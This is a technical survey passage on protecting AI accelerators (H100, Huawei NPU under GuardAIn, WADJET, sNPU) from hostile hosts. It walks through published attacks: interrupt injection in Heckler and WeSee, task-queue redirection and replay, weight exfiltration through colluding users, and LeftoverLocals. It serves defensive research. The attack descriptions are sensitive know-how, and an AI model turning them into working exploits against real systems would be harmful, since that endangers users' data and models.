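On an ordinary H100, the driver has a copy engine overwrite the pages it frees. In confidential mode it uses SEC2, the security processor, because SEC2 can check signed commands:

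1. The driver in the confidential VM writes the erase commands to a buffer in unprotected host memory.
2. It computes a MAC over the erase commands, and another over the commands that report completion, with a key reserved for scrubbing.
3. It adds the buffer to SEC2's queue and rings the doorbell.
4. SEC2 recomputes the MACs and runs the commands only if they match.
5. SEC2 writes a completion signal, which the driver reads.

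The host can read these commands but cannot change them undetected. Older versions of the driver signed them with a key that also served other purposes. Newer versions have separate scrubbing keys, including an encryption key that nothing uses yet. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the command buffer.

The completion signal is unprotected, so a host could forge it before SEC2 has erased anything, as it could on the Ascend if the completion queue were writable. The damage would probably be smaller on the H100, because the pages lie in a protected region that the host cannot read. But the driver might give the pages to another program in the same VM while they still hold the previous program's data, or a late erasure might destroy new data. Gu and colleagues do not demonstrate an attack on the signal.

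On the H100, SEC2 can trigger a reset in which the GPU deletes all the shared keys and wipes its memory before that memory becomes visible on the bus. GuardAIn needs the same guarantee. The description of the H100's reset is based largely on NVIDIA's patents, and Gu and colleagues report no experiment in which they reset a GPU and searched its memory for old data.

The H100 also uses confirmations to keep some of its work in order. For memory-management commands, the driver uses 16 launch channels, each of which repeatedly decrypts the next set of commands into the protected region and then runs them. A partner channel tracks each launch and moves the launch channel's queue pointer forward by two places, so every cycle begins with decryption. The queues and pointers are in the protected region, where the host can't reach them. The GPU encrypts the progress signals it returns to the driver,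 a protection that SEC2's completion signals lack.

When a program on the GPU accesses memory that it should not, the GPU reports the fault to the driver through host memory. The GPU's control processor encrypts each report and attaches an authentication tag, so the host cannot forge a report or change one undetected. The host can still see a counter that shows when new faults arrive.

### TDISP's four states

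TDISP, the PCIe protocol for attaching devices to confidential VMs, uses explicit states to handle interruptions. AMD (2023) describes it in a white paper on SEV-TIO, the extension that connects such devices to SEV-SNP confidential VMs. The paper sets out design goals and reports no tests.

TDISP divides a device into interfaces that the host can assign to different VMs. A security module on the device manages the interfaces' states, following instructions from a security manager on the host. On AMD systems, the security manager is the PSP.

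| State | What it allows | What can happen next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlocked | The host can configure the interface freely, but the interface cannot reach a confidential VM's private memory | The PSP asks the device to lock it |
| Locked | Security settings can no longer change, the interface cannot perform DMA, and the VM inspects it | The PSP starts it or unlocks it, or the device detects an error |
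| Run | The interface can use DMA on private memory that the VM has opened to it, and its security settings stay fixed | The PSP unlocks it, or the device detects an error |
| Error | The device has detected a condition that could expose the VM's data | The PSP asks the device to recover, which returns the interface to Unlocked |

In the Locked state, the VM examines the device's certificates, its firmware measurements, and a report of where its registers appear in memory. AMD locks the settings first so that the host cannot change them during the inspection. GuardAIn locks memory before verifying the model for the same reason.

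A host can push a running interface into the Error state by changing the addresses at which its registers appear. Device makers can define further errors. The hypervisor can also take a device away from a VM at any time, without the VM's cooperation, because cloud providers need to recover hardware from a VM that has crashed. TDISP therefore allows interruptions, as GuardAIn does, but it also requires the device to purge the VM's data after an interruption, before returning to Unlocked. Dhar and colleagues give no comparable description of what must happen after an aborted run.

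The purge may not always happen, because AMD designed the removal process to free the host's resources even if the device does not respond or is no longer in the machine. In those cases, the PSP cannot confirm whether the purge took place. If the device later returns to service, the old data is safe only if the device erased it on its own, for example during its reset.

The host's software carries messages between the PSP and the device, writing them into a mailbox on the device and returning the replies. The PSP and the device encrypt and authenticate these messages, so a hostile host can delay or drop them but cannot forge them. GuardAIn does not need to encrypt its confirmations because the scheduler and the memory manager are on the same chip. AMD's version is also exposed to any weakness in the PSP, such as the one BreakFAST exploited.

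### TDISP support in Linux

Linux developers are adding TDISP in four stages:

1. encryption of the PCIe link, set up by the host;
2. locking and accepting a device, on both the host and the guest side;
3. secure DMA and register access;
4. attestation, using the device's certificates and measurements.

Linux 6.19 added link encryption. In the kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, Dan Williams, who submitted the code, described a common core that several vendors had agreed on. Three vendors had written implementations for their own processors, but this release included only the one for AMD. The message describes the full TDISP procedure as the next phase of work.

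Patches for the second stage followed in February, when Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed guest support for AMD's version. An administrator inside the confidential VM writes to one file to lock the device and to another to accept it, then loads the device's driver, after which DMA to the VM's private memory should work. Attestation belongs to the fourth stage, so a VM with only the second stage would have to accept a device without the kernel's planned support for checking its certificates and firmware. A user who relied on that step alone could trust a device with outdated firmware.

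Arm's version was further along in this respect by April. *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM*, the fourth draft of a proposal for Arm's confidential VMs, has the guest check digests of the device's certificate, measurements and interface report, and turns on DMA only after attestation succeeds. The draft was still labeled "request for comments", which kernel developers use for code they do not yet consider ready.

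The lock operation proposed in *[PATCH 5/7] PCI/TSM* leaves the device to check that its own configuration is secure and to enter the Error state if someone changes it. Linux can request a transition, but it has to rely on the device to refuse changes afterwards. A cloud provider therefore needs devices whose firmware implements the states correctly, as well as the kernel code.

### Malicious interrupts against confidential VMs

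The interrupts described so far only cause delay. Two attacks from ETH Zurich in 2024 showed that an interrupt can also change the state of the program it interrupts.

A confidential VM has to accept some interrupts from the hypervisor, which passes on events from timers, disks and network cards. Each interrupt has a number, and the VM's kernel has a handler for each number it uses. In *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024), a hostile hypervisor sends numbers that no device would use.

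32-bit Linux programs traditionally used interrupt 128 to request a service from the kernel. Its handler puts the kernel's answer in the RAX register. If the hypervisor sends this interrupt while an ordinary program is running, the program resumes with a different value in RAX, although it never requested a service. Because many functions return their results in RAX, the hypervisor could time the interrupt to change the outcome of a password check. This bypassed authentication in OpenSSH, a remote login program, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. The attack worked on both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor could also send the interrupts that signal errors such as division by zero, which made statistical and text-analysis programs produce wrong results.

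*WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) used interrupt 29, which exists only on AMD's confidential VMs. A VM normally raises it when it needs the hypervisor's help, and the handler copies selected data between the VM and a page that both can read. When the hypervisor sent the interrupt itself with a false reason, the handler copied data that should have stayed private. The researchers extracted the encryption keys for a web server's traffic, changed the firewall rules, and opened a shell with full administrator rights.

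To protect the handler for interrupt 128, Linux developers first disabled support for 32-bit programs by default in confidential VMs, and later made the handler detect requests from outside the VM. They also made the handler for interrupt 29 check that the instruction the VM was executing matches the stated reason for the interrupt. These changes fix individual handlers, and another could have a similar flaw. AMD's Secure AVIC is a more general defence because it lets the VM decide which interrupt numbers the hypervisor may send. Linux added guest support for it in 2025, but it also requires processor support.

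GuardAIn's forced order would not have stopped either attack, because neither attack skipped a phase. In both, trusted code caused the damage by changing something at the wrong moment. The security analysis by Dhar and colleagues considers only interrupts that delay the memory manager or the encryption. To hold, the analysis must also assume that no handler on the NPU alters the state the order depends on. The control CPU runs a small Linux kernel, processes every command message from the host, and manages the SMMU. If one of its handlers could change the list of locked regions while the memory manager was using it, the manager might confirm a lock that it had not completed.

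A host has less control over the NPU than a hypervisor has over a VM. A hypervisor decides when each of the VM's virtual processors runs, so it can pause one at almost exactly the right instruction. GuardAIn's host can only send messages over PCIe, and it cannot choose an arbitrary handler or supply a false reason for an exception inside the NPU. Between launch and unlocking, the firmware could limit the host further by ignoring everything it sends except a reset. Dhar and colleagues do not say whether it does, and blocking interrupts for that long would prevent the host from stopping a run that had hung.

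## Inserting, reordering, redirecting and replaying tasks

Encryption and locking stop the host from accessing plaintext on the NPU, but the host still writes the list of tasks that the NPU runs on that plaintext. A hostile host can therefore try to make the NPU copy the weights into the output. It can also leave out a layer or change the order of tasks, so that the user receives a wrong answer with a valid encryption tag. GuardAIn defends against these attacks with task attestation, which compares the queued tasks with a sequence that the model provider approved.

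### The attacks on the matrix example

The three tasks in the matrix example copy M1 and M2 to the NPU, multiply them, and copy the result, M3, back to the host. Their binaries, B1, B2 and B3, start at 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30. Suppose the NPU's memory also holds a fourth binary, B4, at 0x40, which copies data from one part of that memory to another. The same model provider wrote B4 for another purpose, so it has a valid MAC.

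| Attack | What the NPU runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | B1, B2, B3 | The user gets M3 |
| Added copy | B1, B2, B4, B3 | M1 overwrites M3 in the output |
| Dropped task | B1, B3 | The user gets whatever the output region held before |
| Swapped tasks | B1, B3, B2 | The same, because the copy runs before the multiplication |
| Redirected PC_START | B1, B4, B3 | M1 goes into the output and no multiplication takes place |
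| Resent job | B1, B2, B3, then the same again | The NPU repeats work that the user approved once |
| Change after launch | The approved list during the check, then B4 in place of B2 | The same as redirection |

GuardAIn's rule against overlapping buffers does not stop the added copy task, because the host declares a correct output region and the task then copies the weights into it. The NPU encrypts that region under the data provider's key, K_D, so a data provider working with the host could read M1.

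Dropping or swapping tasks makes the result wrong, sometimes without obvious signs. For example, a layer might multiply its input by the weights (1, 1) and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (2, −3), the multiplication gives −1 and ReLU turns that into 0. If the host swaps the two operators, ReLU turns the input into (2, 0) and the multiplication gives 2. Later layers can process either result. Dropping a task can also remove a safeguard that the model provider built in.

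Replaying an inference job mostly wastes time, because the same input gives the same output. But replaying a training step changes the weights again. If an update subtracts 0.1 from a weight, running it twice subtracts about 0.2.

### How GuardAIn checks the tasks

Dhar and colleagues use two MACs, P1 and P2. P1 ties the queued tasks to a list of operator addresses. P2 ties the binaries at those addresses to the model provider's sequence. K_M is the key that the NPU shares with the model provider. The protocol has ten steps:

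1. The model provider computes a tag for each binary, such as t1 = MAC(K_M, B1). It then computes a tag for the whole sequence, S = MAC(K_M, t1 ∥ t2 ∥ t3), where ∥ means joining end to end. It sends the encrypted model and S to the host, and S to the data provider.
2. The host's runtime chooses addresses for the binaries: 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30.
3. The driver copies the encrypted model to the NPU, and the runtime writes three tasks with those PC_START values.
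4. The host sends the address list to the data provider.
5. The data provider computes P1 = MAC(K_D, address list) and P2 = MAC(K_D, S), and returns both.
6. The host calls executeModel and passes P1 with it. The task scheduler has the memory manager remove the host's mappings.
7. The scheduler reads the PC_START values from the queue, computes their MAC under K_D, and aborts if it differs from P1.
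8. The scheduler starts a checking operator on the AI CPUs.
9. The host sends this operator P1, P2 and the address list.
10. The operator checks P1 against the value that the scheduler verified. It decrypts the binary at each address, checks its tag, and recomputes S from the tags in list order. If MAC(K_D, S) equals P2, it decrypts the weights.

The example treats copies between host and NPU as operators with their own binaries. In the complete system, the host copies the encrypted input to the NPU before launch and copies the encrypted result back after the run, so a real list would presumably contain only the model's own operators. For training, the model provider compiles the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update into one graph in advance, so one list covers all three.

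P1 only shows that the address list in the queue matches the one on the AI CPUs. The data provider receives the list from the untrusted host and cannot tell whether the addresses are right. GuardAIn needs P1 because the scheduler reads the queue while the AI CPUs read the binaries, so the host could otherwise queue 0x10, 0x40, 0x30 and give the AI CPUs the correct list. The scheduler could probably pass its own list to the AI CPUs through memory that the host cannot reach, as it does when it requests the lock. That would save the data provider a message each time a model loads.

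P2 needs both K_M and K_D. A data provider working with the host can compute a MAC under K_D for any message, but it cannot compute S for a new sequence without K_M. The outer MAC lets an honest data provider confirm which approved sequence it expects, so the host cannot run the wrong model undetected when the model provider has encrypted two models with different operators under K_M.

### A redirected task and a swapped task

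The host could change task 2's PC_START from 0x20 to 0x40 so that the NPU copies M1 to the output instead of multiplying. If the host obtains P1 for the original list and then edits the queue, the scheduler computes a MAC over 0x10, 0x40, 0x30, which does not match P1, and the run stops at step 7.

The host could instead send the altered list to the data provider, who would return a valid P1 for it, so step 7 would pass. In step 10, the AI CPUs would decrypt the binary at 0x40 and find B4, whose tag t4 is valid. But MAC(K_M, t1 ∥ t4 ∥ t3) differs from S, so the result would not match P2 and the run would stop. If the host had put its own code at 0x40, the run would have stopped earlier, because the host cannot compute a valid tag without K_M.

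Suppose the host swaps tasks 2 and 3, so that the queue holds 0x10, 0x30, 0x20. If it does this after the data provider has computed P1, step 7 fails, as before. If the data provider has approved the swapped list, step 7 passes, and so do the tag checks, because all three binaries are genuine. The AI CPUs then compute MAC(K_M, t1 ∥ t3 ∥ t2), which differs from S because the tags are in a different order, so the P2 check fails.

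The host could also leave the queue unchanged and swap the binaries, putting B3 at 0x20 and B2 at 0x30. The honest P1 still matches because the addresses have not changed, but the AI CPUs again find the tags in the wrong order. They also detect added or dropped tasks, which change the number of tags in the sequence.

### Locking the queue before checking it

Step 6 has to come before step 7. If the host could still write to the queue during the check, it could wait for the check to pass and then change 0x20 to 0x40 before an AI Core started task 2. In a large model, the later tasks would stay exposed for most of the run. Once the NPU has removed the mapping, the scheduler starts the same tasks that it checked. The binaries need the same protection, or the host could overwrite B2 after step 10 without changing the task.

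Task attestation therefore depends on the lock also blocking the host's access to the queue, as the broader of its two published accounts describes. The scheduler could also copy the queue into private memory and check the copy, much as the H100 copies its first firmware image before verifying it.

The lock also removes the need to repeat every check, because the binaries stay locked after the first run and their tags cannot become outdated. The scheduler's firmware records all tasks submitted since the previous run ended and checks their PC_START values when the next launch command arrives. However, the lifecycle diagram shows attestation only once, when the model loads. These descriptions are consistent if the scheduler repeats the P1 check at every launch and the AI CPUs check P2 only at the first, but Dhar and colleagues do not state this explicitly.

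Two features of the Ascend software complicate the check. Tasks in a persistent stream run again without being resubmitted, so a record of newly submitted tasks might not include the repeated runs. A model can also use several streams at once, and its result then depends on which stream waits for which. The published example has a single queue and covers neither case.

### Data addresses and repeated launches

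Each task contains PC_START and the addresses of its arguments and workspace. The published protocol computes P1 over the PC_START values and P2 over the binaries' tags, and the description of the prototype also mentions PC_START but not the other addresses. Neither description explains how the NPU checks the data addresses.

Changing one of these addresses could have the same effect as adding a task. In the example, task 3 copies the result from 0xf5. If the host changed the source to 0xf1, the approved copy operator would deliver M1, while PC_START stayed at 0x30 and P1 and P2 still matched. Two layers often use the same multiplication binary with different weights, so swapping their argument addresses would apply the weights in the wrong order without changing the list.

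GuardAIn may not have this flaw. The firmware may check fields that the paper leaves out, and the memory manager, which tracks every region and its direction of transfer, might reject the altered copy. Dhar and colleagues state in general terms that task attestation prevents the host from manipulating the tasks. A test could settle the question by changing one argument address before launch and checking whether the run aborts.

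Adding the argument addresses to P1 would not be enough, because the host chooses them and the data provider would be approving addresses it has no way to verify. The model provider could instead authenticate a description of the data flow, such as "task 2 reads M1 and M2 and writes M3", and the NPU could compare it with the actual addresses.

Similarly, the model provider attaches a MAC to each encrypted block of weights, and if the MAC does not cover the block's place in the model, the host could swap two blocks of equal size. The provider could include a layer number in the extra data that AES-GCM authenticates alongside the ciphertext, but the paper does not specify whether the provider does this.

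The ten steps also include no counter. New session keys make old values of P1 and P2 useless, but within a session an unchanged task list produces the same MACs, so a second launch would pass. Inference requires repeated launches because every prompt runs the same tasks. In training, however, a second launch on the same batch could update the weights twice. A launch counter in the firmware would prevent that. Numbering the encrypted inputs and accepting each number once would also work, because a repeated launch would then have no valid input.

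### Graviton's counted commands

In GuardAIn, the untrusted host writes the tasks and the NPU compares them with an approved sequence. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) instead has trusted software write the commands. It proposes a GPU that runs kernels in isolation from all other software on the host, including the driver, operating system and hypervisor.

According to El-Hadedy, the trusted application encrypts and authenticates groups of commands, and a counter protects against dropped, repeated or reordered ones. The GPU's command processor, which reads incoming commands, verifies each group. If the host resends group 7, or holds it back and sends group 8, the counter doesn't match and the GPU rejects the group it receives.

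Graviton requires changes to the GPU's command processor, but not to the CPU or to the GPU's cores or memory controller. The evaluation in *Graviton* emulated the new hardware features on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and measured overheads of 17% to 33%.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that protecting individual commands is not enough for AI. A model is a chain of dependent operators, such as ReLU followed by a matrix multiplication and then softmax. A host that can add, change or reorder operators can falsify the result or leak weights even if every operator is genuine. They cite Graviton as an example of this weakness and recommend authenticating the whole sequence, as GuardAIn does.

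This objection is hard to reconcile with a counter that already rejects reordered commands, since the host cannot rearrange a correct sequence issued by the trusted application. It is stronger when the model provider and the data provider distrust each other. The counter ensures that commands arrive as the application sent them, but it gives the model provider no evidence that the application sent the approved model. A data provider who controls the application could add a command that copies the weights and number it correctly. P2 would reject that sequence because the model provider never authenticated it.

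### Trusted monitors that check a whole task

StrongBox and CAGE protect accelerators on Arm systems by giving the job of starting tasks to the secure monitor on the CPU. The host's driver still prepares each task. Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*, describe CAGE, which uses realms, the protected areas in Arm's newer confidential computing architecture. Applied to the matrix multiplication, it works like this:

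1. The user sends M1 and M2 to a realm over a secure channel. The host receives only the operator code and descriptions of the buffers, such as their sizes.
2. The user also sends the realm a signature, in practice a MAC, over the code, the descriptions and the expected order of tasks.
3. The host's driver builds a stub task, which has the structure of the real one but contains no sensitive data.
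4. The monitor verifies the descriptions and creates the real buffers in the realm. It also checks the driver's page-table entries for duplicate or illegal mappings.
5. The monitor blocks the host's access to the accelerator's registers, the code and the task's metadata. It then verifies the code and replaces the stub buffers with the real ones.
6. The monitor checks that no other task is hiding on the accelerator, then writes the start command itself.

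CAGE's monitor creates the buffers and sets the pointers to them, so the host cannot choose where the operator reads M1 or writes M3. This protects the data addresses more directly than GuardAIn's published protocol does. CAGE also locks the registers before it checks the accelerator's status, so the host cannot change the status afterwards.

Replay protection is less complete. Following earlier work, Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest adding version numbers to the integrity check, but do not describe building this. El-Hadedy found that StrongBox detects reordered tasks, but she found no description of protection against repeated ones. A third Arm design, GR-T, deliberately allows repetition. It records a GPU workload's register accesses in the cloud, signs the recording, and lets a small trusted program on the device replay it many times.

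CAGE added 1,301 lines of code for GPUs and 140 for FPGAs, and its overhead on the benchmarks was 9.61% to 16.30%. StrongBox's overhead was 4.70% to 15.26%. Both work without new accelerator hardware but depend on a correct monitor on the CPU, which GuardAIn's designers chose not to trust.

El-Hadedy also describes GuardNN, an FPGA prototype that hashes a run's inputs, outputs and instructions and signs the hashes. A user can then detect tampering after the run, which may be enough to reject a false result but is too late if the altered run has already leaked the weights.

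### WADJET and jobs mixed from approved parts

The accelerator in WADJET, which El-Hadedy described in November 2026, has no task queue, and the host starts each job with 12 separate register writes. Authenticating each write does not stop a host from combining writes from two approved jobs.

El-Hadedy tested this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs, using random addresses and matrix sizes. For each pair, the host sent the first writes of one job and the remaining writes of the other. Twelve writes allow 11 split points, which gave 11,000 attempts:

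| Rule | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| A tag on each write | 8,000 attempts started an unapproved configuration |
| A tag on each write, with numbers that must increase | The same 8,000 |
| A tag on each write, with consecutive numbers | No unapproved job started, but the first writes reached the registers |
| One tag for the whole job | No write reached the accelerator |

The other 3,000 attempts split the writes at the last three points. The last three writes, two for control settings and one for the start bit, are the same in every job, so these mixtures were identical to an approved job. Because every attempt that could produce an unapproved configuration did, the 3,000 attempts are not evidence that checking each write worked.

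Requiring the numbers to increase does not stop the host from combining writes from different jobs. It can send writes 1 to 5 of an early job followed by writes 6 to 12 of a later one, and the numbers still rise. El-Hadedy relates the rules to ShEF and Salus, two FPGA designs that check register messages one at a time, but used the model to test only the rules, not the implementations of those systems.

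WADJET checks the whole job in a gate between the processor and the accelerator's registers:

1. An authority on a separate board encrypts and authenticates all 12 writes together with a sequence number. It uses Ascon-AEAD128, a standard authenticated cipher for small devices.
2. The host loads the sealed job into the gate.
3. The gate decrypts it into a quarantine buffer and checks the tag.
4. The gate compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted, and rejects the job if the number is not higher.
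5. The gate stores the new number.
6. The gate writes the 12 values to the accelerator, with the start bit last.

Step 5 comes before step 6 so that a job that fails partway through cannot run again. Because the start bit is written last, an error on an earlier write leaves the accelerator configured but idle.

### WADJET's tests and proof

For the hardware test, El-Hadedy used a small FPGA board running the matrix work of a 30-layer language model. Each layer needs seven multiplications, so one run sends 210 jobs. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs in 100 runs, and none of 14,700 attacks:

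| Attack | Attempts | Released | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered tag, address, size or control settings | 12,600 | 0 | Tag check |
| Approved job sent again | 2,100 | 0 | Sequence check |

After every rejection, the gate accepted a fresh approved job without a restart. It rejected a job captured before a restart because the authority had changed the key. In the runs logged on one board, the accelerator's output matched a software reference for all 1,980 jobs compared.

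The hardware tests did not include mixed jobs. Every approved job on a board used the same three data addresses, so two jobs could differ only in their matrix sizes. The tests show that the logic around the cipher responds correctly to its result, but they are weak evidence of the cipher's strength, because a 128-bit tag is not expected to fail by chance in 14,700 attempts.

The formal proof covers that logic more completely. It considers every possible sequence of bus inputs and treats the cipher as a black box that can return any output. Under those conditions, it shows that:

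- the gate writes to the accelerator only after the cipher has reported a valid tag and the sequence number has passed its check;
- the gate records each number before release and never accepts the same number or a lower one later;
- the host cannot change a job while the gate is processing it;
- the gate releases the writes in order.

The proof has 33 properties and 72 checks on individual words in the buffers. El-Hadedy introduced 12 faults into the design, such as a missing sequence comparison, and the proof failed for each one. This is good evidence that the properties are strict enough to catch real mistakes.

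The proof applies to the hardware description, not the finished circuit, and does not establish that the cipher is correct. It assumes one reset at the start, so it does not cover a host that can reset the gate later. The prototype does not implement secure boot, and an ordinary program loads its key in place of trusted boot software.

The gate also lets a hostile host skip jobs. If the host withholds a job, a later one can still run, and once the gate has accepted it, the withheld job can never run. El-Hadedy treats withholding as denial of service. In a neural network it could also make the answer wrong, because each layer consists of separate jobs and the next layer could run on old data. Requiring consecutive job numbers would prevent this, but execution would halt whenever a job went missing. GuardAIn's sequence check would detect a missing layer before the model started.

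A sealed job takes about 13 microseconds to submit, compared with 3 for a direct start. This is 0.5% to 1.4% of the accelerator's run time per job. It excludes the time the authority needs to seal and deliver the job, which El-Hadedy did not measure.

The designs leave different parts of the problem open:

| Design | Where the check runs | What it covers | Repeated jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
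| GuardAIn | NPU's task scheduler and AI CPUs | Operator binaries and their order; no check of data addresses described | No counter described |
| Graviton | Modified GPU command processor, emulated in the prototype | Groups of commands and their order | Rejected |
| StrongBox | Monitor on the CPU | Whole tasks and their order | Protection not described |
| CAGE | Monitor on the CPU | Code, buffer descriptions and order | Version numbers suggested |
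| WADJET | Gate in FPGA logic | Every register write in a job; jobs can go missing | Rejected |

### Control flow during execution

The checks in the table take place before a task or job starts, so they can confirm that the right code will start but not which path it will take. If an operator has a bug, crafted input may redirect it while it runs.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) illustrates this with a matrix-vector multiplication on a GPU. The operator copies data into a fixed-size array, but takes the amount to copy from an unchecked input. If the amount is too large, the operator writes past the end of the array and can overwrite a return address, which determines where execution continues when a function ends. An attacker who controls the data can then send the GPU to other code. The binary has not changed, so a check such as P2 would still pass.

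A data provider could exploit a bug like this to copy weights into the output. GuardAIn does not claim that task attestation prevents this, because its threat model excludes bugs in the model provider's operators.

WarpGuard, released in July 2026, detects such attacks by recording the path a program takes. Before the run, a trusted system builds a control-flow graph, a map of the program's blocks of instructions and the permitted jumps between them. During the run, added code logs each block as it starts. Threads on an NVIDIA GPU run in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together, so one thread can log for the whole group. A verifier then compares the log with the graph.

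The researchers reproduced a published attack on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. The attack made a function that adds 1 return into one that adds 10. Both functions were in the approved binary, so checking only which blocks ran would have missed the attack. The verifier detected it because the graph had no jump from the end of the first function to the start of the second. To include the second function in the graph, the researchers had to add an otherwise unused call to it.

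WarpGuard also covers attacks at launch. For each place in the CPU program that starts a GPU kernel, a policy lists the permitted kernels and number of threads. Checking launches against this policy would expose a genuine kernel running in the wrong place, much like a redirected PC_START, and a changed thread count, which can alter the result without changing the code. In the prototype, the verifier only lists what it observed, and a person has to compare the list with the policy. The prototype identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast hash function that does not resist deliberate collisions, so a production version would need a cryptographic hash.

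WarpGuard would not work against a hostile host as it stands, because it trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's runtime. It also reports deviations but does not prevent them. A hijacked operator that finds the log in memory may be able to overwrite it before the verifier reads it.

Logging each function made eight AI inference workloads 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and logging each block made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. In tests with simple programs, most of the overhead came from the tools that insert the logging code. Lindenmeier and colleagues propose that future GPUs include a unit that hashes the execution path as the program runs. Such a unit could reduce the overhead, and if the accelerator also signed the hash with its own key, a hostile host could not forge the record.

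## Colluding users, timing leaks and physical access

Even if the NPU locks its memory completely, runs its phases in order and starts only approved tasks, a hostile host can collude with a dishonest customer, time the NPU's work from outside, or open the server and tap its wiring. GuardAIn avoids the collusion problem by never sharing an NPU between customers, but its threat model excludes most timing and physical attacks.

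### One user's prompt in another user's answer

GuardAIn encrypts every result under the data provider's key, so a model provider whose operator copies a prompt into the output cannot read the copy. This works only because there is a single data provider. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob used the same model on the same NPU, each with their own key, and that Bob secretly worked for the model provider:

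1. Alice's browser encrypts her prompt under her key, and the NPU decrypts it.
2. One of the model's operators copies the plaintext prompt into the region reserved for Bob's result.
3. The NPU encrypts that region under Bob's key, as designed.
4. Bob decrypts his result and finds Alice's prompt in it.

The operator passes every check. The model provider wrote it, so its MAC is valid and it runs in the approved order. No buffers overlap, and no plaintext reaches the host. Dhar and colleagues therefore allow only one inference user on an NPU, even if all the users want the same model.

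They suggest that a shared NPU would need two additions. One is a tag on each page of memory identifying the user who owns it, so that the hardware could stop a task running for Bob from reading Alice's pages. The tags would not be enough alone, because users of one model share its weights and workspace. An operator running for Alice could save her prompt in the workspace, and another running for Bob could read it there.

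The other addition, taint tracking, would block this route. The NPU would mark data from Alice's prompt and anything computed from it, and keep marked data out of Bob's output. Dhar and colleagues built neither mechanism. Tracking could add a lot of overhead for language models, because servers usually process several prompts as one batch. A single matrix multiplication then handles Alice's and Bob's rows together, and the NPU would have to track each row separately, since marking the whole result would block every answer. Both additions also need a page table that the host cannot edit, but in GuardAIn the host's runtime manages the page table.

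Bob could receive Alice's prompt even if they use the NPU at different times. GuardAIn erases Alice's input after each run, but the weights and workspace stay decrypted until the session ends, and operators can write to them. An operator could hide her prompt there and release it when Bob's request arrives. A safe handover therefore requires erasing the model and its workspace and loading the model again, which takes about 26 seconds for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GuardAIn erases the model when a session ends, so each session must serve only one data provider.

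Dhar and colleagues also defend single tenancy on grounds of speed. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into slices, each with a proportionally smaller share of the memory bandwidth, which slows a chatbot's replies. They concede that sharing a GPU would help with small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA's design for confidential GPUs allows slices, but every mode listed in its August release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) assigns whole GPUs, either one or a group of eight.

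### Data left in the accelerator's local memory

Users who take turns on an accelerator can also leak data through the small, fast memory inside its cores, called local memory on GPUs and a scratchpad on NPUs. Programs address it by index, and it has no address in main memory, so removing entries from the SMMU does not protect it. If nobody clears it between tasks, the next task can read what the last one left.

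LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2024, leaked data between users on real GPUs. An attacker's program read local memory without first writing to it and recovered enough to follow another user's chat with a language model. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a design for NPUs built into phone and car chips, lists GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination as affected.

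One fix is to clear local memory before another user's task starts. Feng and colleagues found that this can slow an NPU that switches tasks often, because the NPU has to save the interrupted task's data and restore it later. Clearing after every operator reduced performance by more than 25%. Clearing less often reduces the slowdown but makes urgent tasks wait too long. Clearing also doesn't help when two tasks use the scratchpad at the same time.

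GuardAIn needs to clear local memory only when one customer replaces another, so the overhead would be negligible. Dhar and colleagues describe erasing the NPU's main memory but do not mention the buffers inside the AI Cores. If Huawei's firmware does not already clear those buffers, a short operator could overwrite them at the end of each session.

### How sNPU separates concurrent tasks

Feng and colleagues wanted tasks to run side by side because most of the workloads they examined used less than half the computing capacity of a core in Google's TPU, another AI accelerator. On a phone, a confidential model might run next to a model from an unvetted app. Phone makers often reserve one NPU core for secure work, which leaves that core idle much of the time.

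sNPU instead gives every core and every scratchpad line an identity bit, 1 for secure and 0 for non-secure. Only a privileged instruction can change a core's bit. In a scratchpad that belongs to one core, the rules are:

- the core can read a line only if their bits match;
- the core can write to any line, and the line then takes the core's bit.

Overwriting a secret, which the second rule allows, reveals nothing about it, and the secure task cannot read the altered line by mistake because the bits no longer match. Where several cores share a scratchpad, non-secure cores can neither read nor write secure lines. A line there becomes secure when a secure core uses it and stays secure until a privileged instruction resets it. Most scratchpad lines hold 128 bits, so one more bit adds about 0.8% to their size.

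Large models run on several cores that pass intermediate results over a network inside the chip. A hostile driver could put its own task on a core meant to run one of the model's layers, and receive that layer's input. In sNPU, the first part of each packet carries the sender's identity bit, and a core with a different bit rejects the packet. Trusted software called the NPU Monitor also checks which cores the driver has assigned, because a model set up for a two-by-two block would send some of its data to cores outside its group if the driver gave it a row of four.

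Feng and colleagues built a prototype of sNPU on an FPGA with an open-source NPU. The added hardware used less than 1% more chip resources, and the time spent checking memory accesses fell from as much as 20% of run time to almost nothing. sNPU saves this time by replacing page-table lookups with a few registers that hold the address translations and access permissions. It also saves energy by checking each DMA request once, where an IOMMU checks every 64-byte packet.

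sNPU uses a single bit to separate secure tasks from non-secure ones, so two secure tasks from different owners carry the same bit. Their separation depends on the NPU Monitor, which refuses overlapping scratchpad allocations. sNPU would not stop the attack on Alice either, because the copying happens within one approved model whose cores all have the same bit. It also trusts software on the CPU, which GuardAIn aims to avoid.

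### What an observer can see on the H100

A host can observe data transfers even when it cannot read the data. On NVIDIA's H100, the driver in the confidential VM and the GPU's control processor exchange commands through memory that the host can read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, from IBM and Ohio State, recorded these exchanges in the driver and identified the commands using 1,588 encodings from NVIDIA's development kit. It then dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would.

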